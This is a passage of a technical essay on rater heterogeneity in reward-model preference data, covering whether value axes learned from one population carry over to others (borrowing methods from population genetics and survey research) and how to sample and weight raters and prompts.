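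If one rater of every type judges every pair, a method can recover the average reward exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues do this by using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that everyone agrees on one response rather than the other depends on the sum, across types, of the differences in reward between the two responses. To test the method, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF with artificial raters who preferred long, short or medium texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

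For the test, the researchers redrew the artificial raters' choices on each pair until all three agreed. Real raters' choices can't be redrawn this way, so with real data the method would have to discard every pair that raters disagreed about. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any exact method that trains the language model directly on the choices must also discard those pairs. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing the types.

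Assumptions about raters can also replace identifiers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) represents each person's preferences as a direction in a space of known features. In that model, one comparison per person is enough to find the average preference, and two are enough to find how preferences are distributed across the population. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which allows raters' rewards to take any values. The linear model assumes that every direction has length 1 and that one direction determines all of a person's preferences, so win rates on many pairs can distinguish populations that look identical on a single pair.

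Halpern and colleagues list other sources of information that developers could easily collect. Asking raters for the best of three responses can reveal more about the mix of preferences than asking for the better of two, given some assumptions about how people choose. The time a rater takes to decide can also help indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't show.

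## Whether value axes carry over to other populations

Knowing which choices came from the same person helps an analyst place that person on a rater axis, but the axis is still learned from the people in the dataset. Developers often want to apply it to other people, such as users in a country where they recruited no raters. Whether the axis carries over depends on the answers to three questions, each with its own test.

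| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do people in the new population differ along the same axes? | Compute axes separately in each population and compare them |
| Does a position on an axis mean the same thing in both? | Check whether people with the same position answer the same questions alike |
| Do positions predict choices in the new population? | Measure accuracy on people left out of the training data |

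The same value axis can appear in two populations but mean different things. In each of two countries, some raters might prefer formal responses and others casual ones, but formality could signal respect in one country and coldness in the other. A reward model could also predict choices well in a new country because people everywhere like accurate answers, even if its axes don't capture how people in that country differ from one another.

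### Placing new people on old axes

Geneticists routinely use projection, which places new people on axes computed from other people's data without changing those axes. They subtract the original sample's averages from the new person's data, multiply each entry by its weight on the axis, and add up the results.

McVean showed that someone with mixed ancestry from populations A and B falls between them in proportion to that ancestry. If A is at 0.5 and B is at −0.5, a person with 70% of their ancestry from A should be at 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Unequal samples would move A and B relative to zero, but the person would still be 70% of the way from B to A.

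He used this to estimate the ancestry of 20 African Americans. He computed an axis from people of European descent in Utah and Yoruba people in Nigeria, then projected the African Americans onto it. Their ancestry was typically 70–90% African across the whole genome, though some individual chromosomes looked almost entirely European. Because he computed the axis from the two source groups alone, other differences among the African Americans had little effect on the estimates.

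However, people with no mixed ancestry can also land between A and B. A person's position on this axis depends on how much more closely they are related to one population than to the other. Suppose population C branched off before A and B separated. Its members are equally related to both, so if A and B are equally diverse, C lands halfway between them, as would someone with one parent from each. If C instead branched off A halfway between the A–B split and the present, it lands where a person with 75% of their ancestry from A would. McVean suggests that running PCA on everyone together may reveal which explanation is right.

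The same confusion can arise with values. Suppose group A likes religious advice, group B likes secular advice, and neither cares whether the advice considers their family's wishes. If the first coordinate measures religion and the second measures family, A is at (1, 0) and B is at (−1, 0). An axis computed from A and B measures only religion. Group C is neutral about religion but cares a lot about family, so it is at (0, 3). The axis places C at 0, which is 1 unit from A, although the actual distance is 3.16. Group D, which is neutral about both, is also at 0 on the axis. An analyst might call both C and D moderate and expect a compromise between A's and B's favourite responses to suit them. It may suit D, but C could reject any response that ignores the family.

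If some comparisons involved family, the analyst could detect the problem by checking how much of each group's data the axis leaves unexplained, which is 3 units for C and nothing for D. Adding enough people from C to the sample would also help. With equal numbers from A, B and C, the variance is 2 for family and 0.67 for religion, so family becomes the first axis. If C makes up 5% of the sample and A and B split the rest equally, the variance is 0.43 for family and 0.95 for religion, so religion stays first. If no comparison involved family, neither approach would work.

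### Why projected people look too moderate

New people projected onto existing axes also land closer to the centre of the plot than the people in the original sample, even when they come from the same populations. This happens because some of the variation an axis captures in its own sample is chance. The effect is stronger on the weaker axes, where chance accounts for more of the variation.

Privé, Luu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient toolkit implementing best practices for principal component analysis*, measured this in 2,490 people from the 1000 Genomes project, which sampled populations around the world. They computed the components from 60% of the people and projected the other 40% onto them. The table shows how much they would have needed to stretch the projected positions to remove the shrinkage.

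| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch needed | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.39 |

The first two components were almost unaffected, but on the seventh, new people appeared about half as far from the centre as they should have. Privé and colleagues recommend a correction that in effect reruns PCA with each new person included, then aligns the result with the original axes. This removed the visible shrinkage but did not work for close relatives of people in the original sample, whose positions it biased in the opposite direction.

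A developer who computed value axes from US raters and then projected Brazilian raters onto them could make the same mistake. The Brazilians might look more moderate than the Americans even if the two groups had identical tastes. To check for this, the developer could leave some American raters out when computing the axes, project them too, and compare the Brazilians with only those Americans.

### Predictions that weaken with distance

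A person's position on an axis may be measured accurately and still predict nothing about them. Geneticists have studied this problem using polygenic scores, which estimate a trait such as height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects in one group and then apply them to others, much as developers learn a reward model's weights from one group of raters and apply them to everyone.

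In 2019, about 79% of participants in the studies behind these scores were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Across 17 body measurements and blood tests, scores based on European data were about half as accurate for people of East Asian descent as for Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African descent.

Accuracy also declines within these broad groups. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores on 371,018 people in the UK Biobank labelled as white British, then applied them to patients in Los Angeles. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data on 20 principal components. The correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across 84 traits. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the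 most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. The scores were about as accurate for that most distant tenth as for the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino people.

Part of that correlation follows from how Ding and colleagues define accuracy. They can't tell from one person's height how well a score works for people like that person, so they use a formula to calculate how certain the prediction should be. Under their model, this certainty falls with distance almost automatically. They also assume that each variant has the same effect in everyone, which is one reason they call the result an upper bound.

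In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a much looser relationship between genetic distance and accuracy. In the UK Biobank, accuracy was extremely noisy from person to person, and genetic distance predicted it poorly. Socioeconomic measures explained it about as well as genetic distance did. The two findings are compatible because distance can predict the average accuracy for a large group even if it predicts accuracy poorly for any one member.

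How far a score carries over also depends on the trait and on the measure of accuracy. For several immunity-related traits, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped almost to zero at intermediate distances. For type 2 diabetes, the share of predicted cases that were real stayed about the same as distance increased, while the share of real cases the score identified rose.

The decline also occurs in scores trained on non-Europeans. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) tested scores for whether people start smoking, using training samples of different ancestries. Accuracy fell with distance from every training sample, though the correlation between distance and accuracy ranged from −0.96 for European ancestry to −0.33 for African ancestry. The correlation may be weaker for African ancestry partly because that score was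 less accurate to begin with and so had less accuracy to lose.

Broad population labels can hide much of the variation within a group. According to *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, the accuracy of polygenic scores differs as much between African ancestries from different regions as between the continental ancestries outside Africa. A single accuracy figure for "African" patients would therefore be misleading, and one for "Asian" raters might be too.

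### Losing accuracy without a change in values

A polygenic score can fail in a new population even if the underlying causes are the same there. Its markers often have no effect themselves but are correlated with a nearby variant that does. If a marker has a correlation of 0.9 with that variant, it captures 0.9² = 81% of the variance that the variant explains. In a population where the correlation is only 0.5, the marker captures 25%, even though the variant has the same effect.

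Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, examined why European-based scores are less accurate in people of African ancestry. For traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, they estimated that differences in how common the variants are and in how markers correlate with each other could explain 70–80% of the lost accuracy. Differences in the variants' effects would then explain at most a modest share of the loss.

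A reward model can learn to favour a stand-in for what raters value. Suppose raters in two countries both want accurate answers. In the first country's language, a chatbot's responses that cite sources are usually accurate, so a reward model trained there learns to favour citations. In the second country's language, the same chatbot often invents its sources. The reward model would predict raters' choices badly there, and an analyst might conclude that those raters care less about accuracy. Worse predictions therefore show that the model doesn't fit the new population, but showing that people's values differ requires other evidence.

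### Comparing two sets of axes

To find out whether two populations differ along the same axes, an analyst can compute the axes separately in each. Every axis has a list of loadings, which are numbers giving how strongly each question or feature counts towards it. The congruence coefficient compares two such lists, *a* and *b*:

φ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² × Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The congruence coefficient φ between two axes equals 1 if their loadings are in the same proportions, 0 if the axes are at right angles, and −1 if the loadings are in the same proportions but with opposite signs. If an axis has loadings of 0.8 on religion and 0.6 on authority in one country, and 0.6 and 0.8 in another, φ is 0.96.

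A high congruence coefficient is easy to get when all the loadings have the same sign. Loadings of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) give 0.94, although two of the three questions count only half as much in the second population. The coefficient can also be misleadingly low. If one country has axes for religion and authority, and another has axes for their sum and their difference, no axis from the first country has a congruence above 0.71 with any axis from the second, even though both sets of axes describe the same plane.

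Procrustes analysis avoids this second problem by comparing whole plots. It moves, rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to bring them as close as possible to the matching points in another set, without changing the relative distances within either. Wang, Zöllner and Rosenberg (2012) used it in *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* to compare PCA plots with maps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.849 for Asia and 0.705 for a worldwide sample. To check that these scores were not due to chance, they shuffled the populations' locations 100,000 times and recalculated the score each time.

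For 23 populations in sub-Saharan Africa, the score was 0.790. Adding four hunter-gatherer groups and the nomadic Mbororo Fulani herders lowered the score to 0.548. The added groups were so distinctive that they formed isolated clusters, but the arrangement of the original 23 populations still clearly resembled their positions on the map. A few unusual groups can therefore produce a low score for a whole plot. Sample size mattered much less in Europe, where reducing the large populations to 50 people each left the score almost unchanged, at 0.777.

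Procrustes analysis needs matched points, which raters from two countries can't provide because they are different people. An analyst could instead match the comparisons that both groups judged, using each comparison's loadings as its coordinates. If the groups judged different comparisons, the analyst would have to match features in a shared reward model, and the result would depend on those features meaning the same thing in both countries.

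### Whether an answer means the same thing

Survey researchers call this condition measurement invariance. Suppose an analyst uses choices between a formal and a casual response to measure respect for authority. A simple model of the choice is

P(picks the formal response) = σ(*b* + *a*θ),

where σ is the logistic function and θ is the person's respect for authority. The loading *a* is how strongly respect affects the choice, and the intercept *b* sets how often someone with θ = 0 picks the formal response. Invariance has three levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

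| Level | What must match across populations | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which axis | Saying that both populations have a similar axis |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing how the axis relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing the populations' average positions |

In a country where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a person at θ = 2 picks the formal response 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.5 in a second country, a person at θ = 2 picks it 73% of the time, and an analyst who assumed equal loadings would place that person at θ = 1.

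Unequal intercepts cause more trouble for comparisons between countries. Suppose *a* is 1 in both countries, but the casual response sounds rude in the second country's language, which raises *b* from 0 to 1. Someone there with no particular respect for authority now picks the formal response 73% of the time, and the analyst places them at 1 instead of 0. The translation makes everyone in that country look more deferential, so recruiting more people wouldn't help.

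To test for invariance, researchers fit a model to each population (the configural level), then require equal loadings (metric), then equal intercepts (scalar), and check at each stage whether the fit gets much worse. Exact equality is hard to achieve, so some researchers allow small differences. The European Social Survey's questions about human values meet the configural and metric levels across countries, but the scalar level only within some subsets of countries. Researchers can therefore use the questions to study how values relate to age or attitudes in many countries, but cannot safely rank all the countries by their average values.

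Preference data has a source of unequal intercepts that surveys don't. Survey questions have fixed wording, but a language model may write good formal answers in English and stilted ones in Hindi. Raters in India would then reject formal answers more often for reasons unrelated to their views on authority.

### Two dimensions for the whole world

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* borrowed two dimensions from the World Values Survey. These dimensions are the best-known attempt at value axes for all of humanity. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) says that "human belief systems boil down to these two major dimensions" of difference between cultures.

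Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe how Ronald Inglehart applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to more than twenty variables on subjects from politics to sexual behaviour. Two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries. That figure does not cover differences between people in the same country.

The survival end of one dimension combines concern about economic and physical security with poor health, low trust in other people and intolerance of foreigners and gay people. These traits go together when we compare countries, but that doesn't mean a person in poor health is likely to be intolerant.

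An example shows how a country-level axis can disappear among individuals. Suppose three countries have average scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) for religiosity and deference to authority. Within each country, both scores have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated. PCA on the three averages finds one axis that explains all the variance. In PCA on equal numbers of individuals from each country, the same axis explains only 57%, and 50% would mean no pattern. Within any one country, there is no leading axis. Someone who is devout but distrusts authority can get the same score on the country-level axis as someone who is lukewarm about both.

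*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* scored individuals on the country-level dimensions, so some of the people who came out as "balanced" may have had strong views that cancelled each other out.

Country averages can be useful even when individual scores are not. With 1,000 people per country in the example, each average has a standard error of only about 0.06, so the countries' order would be clear. Averaging removes individual quirks, but not a mistranslation that affects everyone.

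Inglehart and Welzel defend the country-level map partly with a replication. Researchers repeated the 1990–91 analysis on surveys from 1995–98, which added 23 countries, and found the same two dimensions. This is encouraging, but the analysis pooled the countries, so it doesn't show that each new country would produce those dimensions on its own.

As further evidence, they predicted where 64 countries would fall on the map in the 1999–2001 surveys, using national income, the share of workers in industry or services, years under communist rule, and a constant for each cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe. On average, a country's predicted and observed positions fitted inside a circle covering less than 2% of the map.

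Twelve of the 64 countries had never taken part before, which makes the test harder. Earlier surveys had over-represented rich countries, because researchers found it easier to raise money and recruit colleagues there. Most of the twelve were poorer, and six were predominantly Islamic. The earlier surveys covered few Islamic countries, and most of those had strongly secular governments. Inglehart and Welzel therefore treated the Muslim respondents in Nigeria and India as separate countries when calculating the Islamic constant.

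The predictions make it unlikely that the map is mainly noise or a collection of unrelated translation errors. They are weaker evidence of scalar invariance, because the zone constants came from earlier scores on the same dimensions. If a question mismeasured a value in the same way throughout a zone, the constant would include the error and the model would still predict the resulting scores correctly. The predictions also concern positions on axes the researchers had already chosen, so they don't show that people in the new countries differ from each other mainly along those axes.

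Running the analysis separately in each country is a more direct test. Bañez (2026), in *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, did this for six countries using a later round of the World Values Survey. Three dimensions were relatively robust, but the loadings of particular questions varied between countries. The three dimensions needn't conflict with Inglehart's two, because the study covered moral, political and social attitudes. The varying loadings suggest that a score with fixed weights would measure somewhat different things in, say, Vietnam and the Philippines.

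### Reward models and new populations

There is much less evidence on whether learned preferences carry over. Luo and colleagues tested their response axes on new tasks but not on new populations. Barreto and colleagues' new raters were not real people, and Eldagla and colleagues predicted further choices by the same raters. Orlikowski and colleagues did test their model on people outside its training data, but those people labelled texts instead of choosing between AI responses.

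*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives some evidence on whether people in different countries differ along the same axes. People's choices among professionally translated responses varied widely on both dimensions in all five countries, so the dimensions are at least relevant in each. But the researchers wrote the responses to represent these dimensions, so any disagreement about them was certain to show up, while other disagreements were less likely to.

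Comparing the countries' scores would require accounting for differences in intercepts and noise. A response that sounds mildly traditional in English might sound strongly religious in Hindi, which would change its intercept. Americans also picked the default response far more often than Indians, and the researchers excluded those choices, so the Americans' scores rest on fewer choices and are noisier. That noise would spread the Americans' scores more widely even if the two populations were equally varied.

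The same paper's learning experiments don't test whether preferences learned in one country predict choices in another, because GPT-4o made the choices in the training data. Community Alignment contains human choices, so it could be used for this test. About 66% of its comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF. It also includes groups totaling 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, in all five countries.

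A useful test would separate preferences everyone shares from the axes along which people differ. Suppose a developer leaves out Brazil, trains on the other four countries, and tests three models on Brazilian raters. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy on Brazilian choices |
|---|---|
| One score for everyone, learned in the other four countries | 64% |
| Axes from the other four countries, with each Brazilian placed using a few of their own choices | 65% |
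| Axes from other Brazilians, with each person placed in the same way | 69% |

The first row shows that some preferences carry over. But knowing a person's position on the axes adds 5 points if the axes come from Brazil and only 1 if they come from elsewhere, so most of what distinguishes Brazilians from each other is lost. The 65% alone could therefore make the axes seem to carry over better than they do. The comparison is fair only if both sets of axes come from the same number of choices. Otherwise, the local axes could do worse simply because fewer people contributed to them.

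With real data, the last two rows might both be close to the first. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights barely improved predictions for raters in Community Alignment, even though the test involved no new country. If axes don't improve predictions in the population they came from, we couldn't tell from a similar result in Brazil whether they carry over. Even a clear success in Brazil would be weak evidence about Nigeria or Japan, because Community Alignment has no raters from Africa or East Asia.

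## What representative sampling would require

A dataset can only be representative of a particular population, such as the adults of a country, a chatbot's current users, or everyone its answers affect. If 70% of the users are under 35 but only 35% of the country's adults are, no single sample can match the ages of both groups.

The developer also has to specify which uses the data should represent. If prompts are sampled by how often people send them, recipes and emails might fill most of the dataset. Sampling by how much the answer matters would give questions about medication a larger share. Either method could be reasonable, but the reward model would learn different value axes from each.

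### A population with a 2% minority

Even after choosing a target population, the developer faces a tradeoff in how large to make each group of raters. Equal group sizes make it easier to find out how groups differ, but to estimate how common a view is, each group has to count in proportion to its share of the population.

Suppose 98% of the target population belongs to group A and 2% to group B. When people ask for personal advice, 30% of A and 80% of B prefer answers that consider their family's wishes. Across the whole population, 31% prefer such answers. A sample with equal numbers from each group would give 55% if the analyst averaged the responses without weighting them.

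Weighting corrects this by giving each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of recruiting 1,000 raters, with the groups weighted to 98% and 2% in each case.

| Raters from A | Raters from B | Standard error, whole population | Standard error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
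| 980 | 20 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Recruiting 200 people from group B instead of 20 cuts the error for B by more than two thirds and barely affects the population estimate. But recruiting equal numbers from each group roughly doubles the variance of that estimate, so 1,000 raters give about the same precision as 520 sampled in proportion to the population.

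The same conflict affects the axes. Suppose the importance people attach to family averages 0 in A and 3 in B, with a variance of 1 within each group. Their taste for detail has the same average in both groups, a variance of 1.5, and no relation to their views on family. In the population, the variance for family is 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 9 = 1.18, so the first axis is detail, which people differ about most. In a sample with equal numbers from A and B, the variance for family rises to 3.25, so the first axis becomes family, the main difference between the two groups.

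An analyst who over-samples B, the minority group, can use the unweighted data to show clearly where B lies, then weight the data to show how the axes rank in the population, where family drops back to second place. Publishing only the weighted axes could still hide B, even though the analyst had recruited enough of its members to see it.

Proportional sampling makes such a group very hard to find. By the detection rule from genetics, a 98/2 sample needs about 160 times as much data as a 50/50 sample to reveal the same two groups. But over-sampling requires the developer to know who belongs to B before recruiting them. If recruiters can only find members by screening the general public, they would need to screen about 10,000 people to get 200. And if B's members share an unusual outlook rather than a trait like religion or region, there may be no screening question that identifies them.

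### Recruiting raters

In a probability sample, everyone in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This protects against skews that nobody thought to measure, but not against skews caused by refusals. People who agree to spend an hour comparing chatbot answers may differ from those who decline.

Quota sampling is cheaper. The recruiter adds raters until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and gender, but doesn't control who volunteers within each category. In the earlier example of a recruitment website whose users like detailed answers, a sample could fill every quota and still misrepresent the population's preferences.

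*Population-genetic comparison of the Sorbian isolate population in Germany* (Gross, Tönjes and colleagues, 2011) compared Sorbs, a Slavic-speaking minority in eastern Germany, with other Germans. The 977 Sorbs were a convenience sample that included whole families, while the 1,644 other Germans came from a population-based survey around Augsburg. To remove close relatives, the researchers had to drop 445 of the Sorbs but only 33 of the people from the survey.

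The F_ST between the two populations was 0.0034 with relatives included and 0.0029 among unrelated people. Over-sampling families had therefore exaggerated the difference by about a sixth, though most of the difference was real. Some of the relatedness also reflected the populations themselves rather than the over-sampling, since even a random sample from a few villages would contain cousins. Raters who recruited their friends, or who all worked for one contractor, might resemble each other in the same way.

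### Correcting a sample afterwards

Weighting can correct a skew only on characteristics the developer recorded. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics hardly improved predictions for new raters, so demographic weights might barely change the axes, even when the sample is badly skewed.

Weights also become unstable when groups are small, so pollsters often use multilevel regression with poststratification instead. They divide the population into cells, such as women over 65 in rural areas, and fit a model that pulls the estimate for each small cell towards the general pattern. Then they average the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

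Suppose the average across cells is 50%, and four out of five raters in one cell prefer formal answers. If true rates vary between cells with a variance of 0.01, and a single choice has a variance of about 0.2, the cell's own figure gets a weight of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2/5) = 0.2.

The estimate is then 56% instead of 80%. With 100 raters and the same result, it would be 75%. Such a large adjustment is sensible when five raters are the only evidence, but it makes a small group with unusual views look more ordinary than it is. The method also produces averages for cells, so running PCA on them would miss differences between people in the same cell, as happened with the country-level axes.

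Subsampling discards people instead of weighting them. Because unequal groups bias PCA, Gross and colleagues ran it on seven groups of 50.

| Group | People available | People used |
|---|---|---|
| Augsburg survey, born in Germany | 1,336 | 50 |
| Augsburg survey, born in the Czech Republic | 140 | 50 |
| Augsburg survey, born in Poland | 80 | 50 |
| Sorbs with four Sorbian grandparents | 786 | 50 |
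| Sorbs with one to three Sorbian grandparents | 160 | 50 |
| Utah residents of European descent | 110 | 50 |
| Tuscans | 88 | 50 |

The plot put the Augsburg and Sorbian groups in a plausible west-to-east order, with the Sorbs nearest to the people born in Poland, but the researchers excluded 96% of the German-born people to produce it. For other measures, such as F_ST, they returned to larger samples of 977 or 532 from each population. Changing the sample in this way is good practice because the best sample depends on the question.

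When every group is the same size, a population's share of the sample also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting the Sorbs into two groups gave them 100 of the 350 places, whereas a single group would have given them 50 of 300. Cutting a group to 50 people doesn't make those 50 typical. Most of the people in the study who were born in Poland or the Czech Republic were descended from German minorities there, so Gross and colleagues declined to conclude that Sorbs are genetically further from Germans than ordinary Poles or Czechs are.

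Weighted PCA keeps every rater, but it can't supply information that the sample lacks. If an analyst takes the sample with 980 people from A and 20 from B and gives the groups equal influence, the 1,000 raters provide only about as much precision as 78 equally weighted ones. Recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population and then weighting them down loses much less precision.

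### Real prompts and divisive prompts

Developers can use prompts from real use to learn how a reward model will perform on typical requests, but these prompts represent the people who used a particular service at a particular time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* took its coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Its 13 languages appear in roughly the same proportions as in ShareGPT. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, and Hindi and Arabic are missing.

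Common requests can also leave less room in a dataset for other uses. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts in several open preference datasets. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the four general datasets. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2% to 6% each. People's values might well affect how they like a story told or a difficult email edited, but these datasets contain relatively few such comparisons.

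Choosing prompts because people disagree about them gives more information about how raters differ, but exaggerates how much they differ in everyday use. Suppose two groups' choices differ by 40 percentage points on divisive prompts and not at all on others. If 5% of real prompts are divisive, the average gap in everyday use is 2 points, compared with 20 points in a dataset where half the prompts are divisive.

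Weights can correct this as well. Each divisive prompt would get a weight of 0.1 and each ordinary one 1.9. The developer has to record which prompts came from which source and know how common divisive prompts are in real use. As with the 2% minority, the unweighted data are still useful for finding out what people disagree about.

### How many raters, and how many prompts

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more raters, more prompts, or more judgements from the same raters on the same prompts. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people choose the more formal response. With R raters, P prompts and N judgements in total, the variance of the estimate is

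rater variance / R + prompt variance / P + residual variance / N.

Rater variance measures how much people differ in how often they choose formality, and prompt variance measures how much that rate differs between prompts. The residual covers everything else, including one person's reaction to one prompt. The formula assumes that raters and prompts are independent random draws and that the rating work is spread evenly across them.

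If the rater variance is 0.04, people's rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rater term alone then gives these standard errors:

| Dataset | Raters | Standard error from raters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 0.019 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 0.005 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 0.003 |

These figures stay the same however many judgements each rater gives. With a residual variance of 0.17, HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons reduce the standard error from the residual term to 0.001, so more judgements from the same 115 people would hardly reduce the overall error.

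An uneven workload increases the rater term. If 100 of 1,000 raters do half the work, the term is as large as it would be with only 360 raters sharing the work equally.

The formula also shows how much precision is lost when many raters judge the same prompts. The table assumes 10,000 judgements, variances of 0.04 each for raters and prompts, and a residual variance of 0.17.

| Raters | Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error |
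|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.021 |

To estimate an average, it is best to use each prompt only once. But finding the axes along which raters differ requires people to judge the same prompts, and ten raters per prompt provide some of that overlap with a modest loss of precision. A hundred raters per prompt would fill in much more of the table of raters and prompts, but the table would cover far fewer subjects. With only 100 prompts, the axes might describe the prompts better than they describe people.

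All of this concerns chance error. Adding raters from a skewed source, such as the website whose users prefer detailed answers, would reduce that error but not correct the skew.

The formula also applies to an average, and an axis can be less certain than any average. In the earlier example of bluntness and jokes, a sample of 100 raters typically turned the first axis by about 18°, even with perfect measurements. With 1,500 raters, the error would fall to about 5°. If the two variances were closer together, reaching 5° would take many more raters.

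### Picking the most informative comparisons

Some designs use the data collected so far to decide what to ask next. In a Bradley–Terry model with one feature, a comparison adds

*p*(1 − *p*)*z*²

to the information about the feature's weight, where *p* is the predicted chance that the first response wins and *z* is how much the responses differ on the feature. A pair that the model expects to split evenly gives about five times as much information as one it expects to split 95 to 5. Doubling the difference between the responses quadruples the information.

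This can save a lot of money, especially for features that rarely vary in ordinary responses. But it can also skew the dataset, because a designer who follows the formula will favour pairs that differ greatly. The variance of those differences determines the response axes, so PCA would partly recover the selection rule.

The prediction *p* also comes from a model that learned mostly from the majority. Suppose 97% of group A prefers response X and 97% of group B prefers Y. If 2% of raters are in B and the rest are in A, X wins 95% of comparisons. The model predicts X with high confidence, so the designer stops showing the pair, although it is one of the best for telling A and B apart. Separate predictions for each group would help if the designer knew each rater's group.

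A simple precaution is to choose part of the dataset, perhaps a fifth, at random and to record each comparison's chance of being included. An analyst can then weight the comparisons to reflect ordinary use, although weighting cannot make up for comparisons that had no chance of being selected.

### A theory of sampling people and issues

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both people and issues as samples, whereas most voting theory assumes that everyone votes on everything. Each observation is one person's preference on one issue. People are drawn from a probability distribution that describes the population, and issues from another that makes important issues come up more often. A developer applying the theory to a reward model would therefore have to specify which people and which uses the model should represent.

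In the simplest case, every issue has two options, like a pair of responses. A candidate is a complete set of answers, such as those a particular language model would give, and its score is the share of judgements it agrees with. Qiu asks how many observations make every candidate's score in the sample fall within ε of its score in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. The answer is at least

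(*c*/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where *c* is a constant and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. Choosing the candidate that agrees with the most sampled judgements then comes within 2ε of the best available.

For a linear reward model, V equals the number of features. Under this guarantee, a model that scores 2,048 embedding coordinates could need over 200 times as many observations as one that scores 10 features. That favours models with a few shared axes, provided those axes include what people care about. Qiu doesn't give a value for the constant, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many raters to hire. The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but in real datasets the same rater contributes many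 of them.

Even with a representative sample, the guarantee does little to stop a model from ignoring minorities. The score is an average over people, so a candidate that went against a 2% minority on every issue would lose at most 0.02 compared with one that satisfied them completely.

When issues have three or more options, Qiu proves that no method can meet three conditions together, and a larger sample doesn't help:

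- If everyone prefers one option to another, the result almost never reverses them.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- If people aren't evenly split between two options, the method settles on one order as the sample grows.

Reward models that rank responses by average win rate violate the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how raters compare those two, since raters' opinions of response C can determine whether A scores higher than B.

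This result assumes that a candidate can combine any answers. A further theorem covers cases where some combinations are ruled out. The conflict still returns if people can rank the answers to even one issue in any order. In Qiu's example, a jury sentences two burglars and a fraudster. The jurors won't punish the burglar who stole $5,000 more harshly than the one who stole $50,000, which limits their verdicts on those two. The fraud case is unrelated, so they may rank acquittal, community service and prison in any order.

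The theory also doesn't account for similarity between responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) groups Qiu's framework with work that treats the options as unstructured, meaning that a paraphrase counts as no closer to the original than an opposite opinion does. A developer would still need to down-weight near-copies.

### What developers collect and disclose

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, one of the better-documented datasets, used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions, but they worked in separate pools. In a single pool, that many raters would make the rater term in the error formula very small.

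| Part of the dataset | Share of comparisons | Countries or regions with the most raters |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 12% | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | 22% | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 20% | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

The US, the UK and Canada supplied 85% of the raters for general prompts, and India supplied under 3%. Indian and Egyptian raters mainly judged code, so a comparison of countries across the whole dataset would partly be a comparison of programmers with other raters.

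The company Translated managed the multilingual raters, and Scale AI managed the rest. The multilingual raters gave many more mild preferences, while the other raters more often called one response clearly better. The developers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which made the responses closer in quality. An analyst could easily mistake the difference for a cultural one.

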